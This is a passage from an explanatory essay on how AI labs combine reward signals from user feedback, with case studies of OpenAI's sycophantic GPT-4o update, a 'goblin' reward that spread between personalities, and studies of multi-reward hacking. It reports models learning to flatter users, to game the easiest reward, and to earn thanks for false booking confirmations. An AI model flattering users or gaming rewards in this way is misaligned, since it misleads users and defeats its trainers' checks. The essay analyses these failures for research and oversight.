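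The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had succeeded. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the models judged by the true outcome. This small number may explain the decline, but Kongsilp hasn't tested that, and models in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

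The first night provides the best evidence that bad lessons cause the damage, because every model starts it at about the same level. Across the three versions, seven of 20 models learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of the seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything. But most of what the models learned or lost was the simple skill of completing a purchase. They did so on 19% of test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the products they bought matched the requests no better. A skill that takes longer to learn might not be lost in one night.

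The shopping customers knew whether they had received the right product, but Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, where the result was in a database that the customer couldn't see. The third version generally understood these customers, and they were sincerely grateful, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had been failures. After 30 days of learning from these conversations, the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4% on the test tasks.

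Learning from true outcomes also lowered that model's overall score, to 13%, perhaps because three quarters of its successes came from airline tasks and it lost some ability elsewhere. On the airline tasks, models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%, compared with 2% for those that learned from customers' thanks. Like these customers, the users in Williams and colleagues' study couldn't see what the assistant had done, so they rewarded false booking confirmations.

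### What users can judge, and when

Users are good judges of things they can see and have a right to decide. Someone who asks for a formal email can tell at once whether the draft is too casual. For other tasks, the first reaction covers only part of the result:

| Task | What the user can judge at once | What may emerge later |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an email | Tone, length and whether it says what they meant | How the recipient takes it |
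| Fix a program | Whether the error has gone | A security flaw or a fault elsewhere |
| Book a flight | What the assistant says, unless the airline's own confirmation appears | That there is no reservation |
| Advise a man with a tight chest | Whether the reply is clear and reassuring | Whether he was having a heart attack |

A product can sometimes move information from the last column to the middle one. If a booking assistant displays the airline's confirmation, the customer's thanks become much better evidence. A coding tool can run the tests and show the results before it asks for a rating. But a man at home with a tight chest can't learn from any such display whether it is harmless.

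If training waits for the outcome, the model will have changed by the time the feedback arrives. With an update every five hours, a report that arrives after a week concerns a version more than 30 updates old. The outcome may also depend on a long series of actions, and a single verdict at the end doesn't show which of them was wrong. Jackson and colleagues expect this to matter more as coding agents work for hours without supervision, but they also expect the feedback to become clearer, since the user will be judging finished work.

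Outcomes depend on many things besides the model's answer, so a lab needs data from more users to detect an answer's effect on outcomes than its effect on immediate satisfaction. Suppose a better answer to a health question raises the share of users who say right away that they are satisfied from 50% to 70%. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a lab needs about 100 users in each group to detect this change. If the same answer raises the share who are well a month later by only two points, because most of them would have recovered anyway, the lab needs about 10,000 in each group.

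Reports of outcomes are also subject to selection bias. If a chatbot tells everyone with a tight chest to rest, most will recover and some will return to thank it. People who died can't report back, and many of those who ended up in hospital won't, because they stopped trusting the chatbot. Training on the reports it receives would therefore reward the advice to rest.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things to be polite. Shops and airlines already record these actions. A lab whose chatbot gives medical advice would have to save the chatbot's answers, survey a random sample of past users, and match each survey response to the answer that user received.

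## Combining the signals and deciding what to release

A lab updating a chatbot may have demonstrations by physicians, programs that test code, reward models trained on comparisons, rubric grades and millions of clicks from users. These signals often favour different answers, so the lab has to decide how much each one counts in training. It also has to decide whose opinion counts when people disagree about releasing the finished model.

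### Mixing, routing and adding

Developers can combine signals by mixing datasets, routing each task to its own grader, or adding several rewards together. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training recipe that does all three.

After an initial round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the mix as roughly three quarters reasoning problems and one quarter general requests. These proportions act as weights, because a model learns more from what it sees more often. After this step, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers, rose from 55.8 to 62.1. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 28.2 to 24.9.

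DeepSeek then ran a final round of reinforcement learning, using rule-based checks to score mathematics, coding and logic. It split general requests into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged four times each. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also assessed the reasoning.

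On every kind of task, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. How long a signal is used therefore also affects its influence. Over the whole round, the AlpacaEval score rose to 87.6, while the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect preferences that language models share, since AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge and the training preferences also came from one.

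Other developers divide scoring more finely. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes more than 30 scoring services, several of which may score the same answer. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router sends each attempt at a task to rule-based checks, rubrics or both, and a language model replaces any rule-based check that fails to run.

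Routing keeps a preference for friendly prose from affecting judgments of whether a program works, but only if the router classifies the task correctly. If it misclassified the message from the man with the tight chest as casual conversation, a grader that rewards friendliness might score the reply.

### How goblins spread from one personality to the rest

Even when feedback is routed correctly, what a model learns from it can spread beyond the intended context. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for playing it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward unintentionally favoured creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

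OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch. A later analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

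The reward applied only when the model's instructions told it to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. All the personalities share the same parameters, so a change made for one can affect the others. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught later models the habit again.

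In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding product. Frequent mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to find with a word search. Excessive agreement could spread in the same way and would be harder to detect, because no single word reveals it.

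### How much weight flattery needs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of a weak business plan. One answer is candid and scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user liking. The other is flattering and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for liking. If w is the share of the weight on user liking, the rewards are:

candid answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

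They are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, so the flattering answer wins once liking has more than about 29% of the weight:

| Weight on user liking | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 | Candid |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Flattering |

A small change in the weight on liking near 29% can therefore reverse what the model learns to do. The same can happen if the lab adds a new signal without changing the old ones. Suppose quality has 80 points of weight and liking has 20, so the candid answer wins. The lab then adds a thumbs-up reward with 20 points, which scores both answers exactly as the liking signal does. Liking now has 40 of 120 points, or 33%, so the flattering answer wins.

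The lab could instead require a quality score of at least 0.7. The flattering answer would then fail no matter how much weight user liking had, but liking could still help choose among the answers that pass. A third answer that is candid but kind might score 0.75 for quality and 0.7 for liking. It would beat the blunter candid answer whenever liking had more than about 14% of the weight, so the model would learn to be more tactful without learning to flatter.

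But the limit can be too low or too high. At 0.5, both original answers would pass, and the choice between them would again depend on the weights. If the limit is so high that every answer fails, the model has nothing to learn from unless the lab ranks the failures by quality. A limit also protects only what the quality score measures, so flattery will pass if the grader scores warmth as quality.

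OpenAI multiplies scores in its safety training, which works as a limit in extreme cases. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. An answer with a severe violation scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative, because the helpfulness score takes this into account. OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare this method with training a model either to comply or to refuse. Answers from the new method were safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe when the request was plainly malicious.

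Multiplication is less strict in the middle of the scale. An answer with a borderline violation might score 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and its reward of 0.5 would beat the 0.4 earned by a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Multiplying quality by liking would also still favor the flattering answer about the business plan, which gets 0.54 to the candid answer's 0.32.

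### Why the easiest signal tends to win

A signal's influence can differ greatly from the weight a lab gives it. In methods such as GRPO, which compare a model's answers to the same prompt, a signal matters only if it varies between those answers. Suppose quality has 90% of the weight and liking has 10%, but the answers' quality scores range only from 0.70 to 0.75, while their liking scores range from 0.2 to 0.9. Quality can then change the reward by at most 0.045 and liking by up to 0.07, so liking has more influence despite its smaller weight.

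Developers can put the signals on a common scale before adding them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this for image-generation models, then gives human-preference and rubric rewards equal weight, with a veto against reward hacking. These equal weights worked consistently for two base models without tuning. But rescaling also magnifies tiny differences in a signal that barely varies, and some of those differences are noise.

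How easily a model learns each reward also matters. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studied rules that treat a main reward and a secondary one symmetrically. When one reward was easier to earn, the model began to favour answers that earned it, which led to more of those answers and more reinforcement for them. In the paper's experiments, training always ended up favouring the easier reward, which was never correctness. Measured against an assumed true goal with 90% of its weight on the main reward, the model improved at first and then got worse.

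A lab can adjust the weights during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that raises the weight on any quality that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and lowers it on those the model has already mastered. This gave more balanced results than fixed weights in tests of reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended answers. But a lab doesn't always want balance. If user approval is lagging because the model keeps telling people unwelcome truths, this method would increase the pressure to please them.

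*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) changes the weights on a schedule. Overall impressions count most at the start, and rubrics and automatic checks count more later. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't resolve severe disagreements between graders. Even when a formula combines the conflicting grades into one number, someone still has to decide which grader to believe.

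### The GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval gaining too much influence. The update combined many small changes to the training process that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

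OpenAI believes these changes, including the new reward based on thumbs ratings, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't said what that signal was or how it weighted the rewards, but the effect resembles the example in which a second liking signal changes the outcome. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

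Users' clicks may be especially prone to this problem. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Unlike a paid rater, someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in the verdict.

The A/B test and most of OpenAI's automated tests had gone well. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guide to model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

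The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users opt in to an early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several personalities.

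### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, gave a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

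Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. A member said the team found that HH seemed off, agreeing with users too effusively and pushing too hard to prolong conversations. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

This differs from OpenAI's account. If the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem by name before the launch, rather than just having a vague feeling about tone. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. In that case, OpenAI had the warning but no procedure that required anyone to act on it.

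The A/B test also failed to predict how the public would react. OpenAI's most vocal users immediately complained that ChatGPT praised them too much. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The complaints may have come from a minority whose dislike did not show up in the test's averages. Some people may also have enjoyed the praise until they saw that everyone got it.

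According to The Times, teams at OpenAI concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. They restored a version from late March, called GG, which also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

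Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The HH version was public for only a few days, so these cases are better evidence about ChatGPT in 2025 than about that version. They also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

Lambert, writing days after the rollback, thought OpenAI had made an honest mistake. Researchers trust what they can measure, and a bad feeling about a model is weak evidence compared with what he estimated were hundreds of favourable signals. People who train models' behaviour at several labs had told him they weren't thinking about user retention at all. The Times later reported that how often users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. These accounts could both be true, because a company can optimise for retention without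 its trainers thinking about it if the people who choose between finished versions do.

### LUPO and the memo of December 2025

User choices had shaped GPT-4o well before HH, Sam Schechner and colleagues reported in The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 (reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

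Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. But one version that OpenAI entered anonymously on LMArena did far better than expected. There was also what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump, a sharp rise in the number of daily ChatGPT users.

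A model can become more useful without learning any science, for example by writing more clearly or understanding vague requests. The reported gains could be real improvements, flattery or both, and LMArena votes and daily user counts can't distinguish between them. Some employees warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those signals for later updates.

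OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable than GPT-4o. In the company's tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% of GPT-5's, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua. Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and after they complained, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

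In December, with Google's Gemini 3 ahead on LMArena, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave reaching the top of LMArena as an example of a goal. According to the Journal, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it.

OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". It also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on later models. This is a reasonable policy, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how much weight OpenAI gives each signal or what results would lead it to reduce that weight.

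OpenAI has since used feedback more cautiously in some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* says OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the previous model in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI used the complaints to find hard cases and measured success by accuracy rather than by whether users liked the new answers. It also lets customers choose ChatGPT's personality, as it had promised, although the goblins showed that a reward for one personality can affect the others.

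U.S. state officials have begun to examine these choices. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued the company that October, making many claims similar to earlier ones against Meta. If the cases go to trial, they may reveal more about how OpenAI weighed its signals.

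### When testers object and users approve

There is a good argument for letting expert testers prevail even if users are sensible. A user judges one answer at a time, usually before its consequences are known, while a tester can look for a pattern across hundreds of answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, examined cases in which a chatbot might distort people's beliefs or take over their decisions. Users often asked for this and rated such conversations favourably. Some who sent partners or relatives messages written by the model later wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". The study found such actual harm to be very rare, but an early thumbs-up would still have counted in the model's favour in these cases.

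Harm to a small group can also barely change an average. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 users in each group would include about 70 such people per group. Even if the new version drove all 70 away, the share of users who returned would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If about half of users normally return, the lab would need more than 8 million people in each group to detect that change reliably.

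Labs also have good reason to trust users. A lab's testers are few and may have little in common with the people who use its product. Lambert suggests that lab employees often miss problems because they write clever prompts or use special versions of the models. Testers may also be defending their own taste. If a majority of adults want a warmer chatbot and it remains accurate, a tester's feeling that it is "off" is a poor reason to refuse them one. The angry reaction to GPT-5 showed that users can lose something they value when they are moved to a model that experts consider safer.

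The testers were right about HH, but one success doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. Lambert points out that models often seem strange to the people who test them. To judge the warnings, a lab would need to record them for every release, including releases that turned out well. If testers had objected to nine earlier updates that caused no trouble, their objection to HH would have been much weaker evidence.

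Whether an objection should outweigh user approval depends on what it is about. If it concerns accuracy or safety, user approval shouldn't override it, because users may not be able to see the problem. If it concerns style, the lab has more reason to follow users or offer them a choice. Excessive validation is hard to classify because it can look like a matter of style while making the model less honest. If an objection is vague, the lab should therefore delay the release until someone finds out which kind it is.

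For HH, this could have taken a few days. Model Behavior's complaint was specific enough to test. The team could have written 200 prompts in which people describe bad plans or false beliefs, and had experts compare HH's answers with the current version's without knowing which was which. If HH had endorsed 60 of the bad ideas and the current version 30, the difference would have been very unlikely to be due to chance, and OpenAI could have weighed that measurement against the A/B test results.

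Before seeing any results, labs can also decide which failures will block a release, and give that decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on increasing use. They can also choose in advance at least one measure for the A/B test that they haven't used as a reward. A gradual rollout would limit the harm from problems that get through, as long as someone is reading the complaints.

Besides comparing a new model with the current one, a lab needs an absolute limit. GG was already too sycophantic, so a slightly worse version might have passed such a comparison and set an even lower standard for the next update. The version a lab keeps for rollbacks should meet the same limit, or a rollback may only restore a milder form of the problem.
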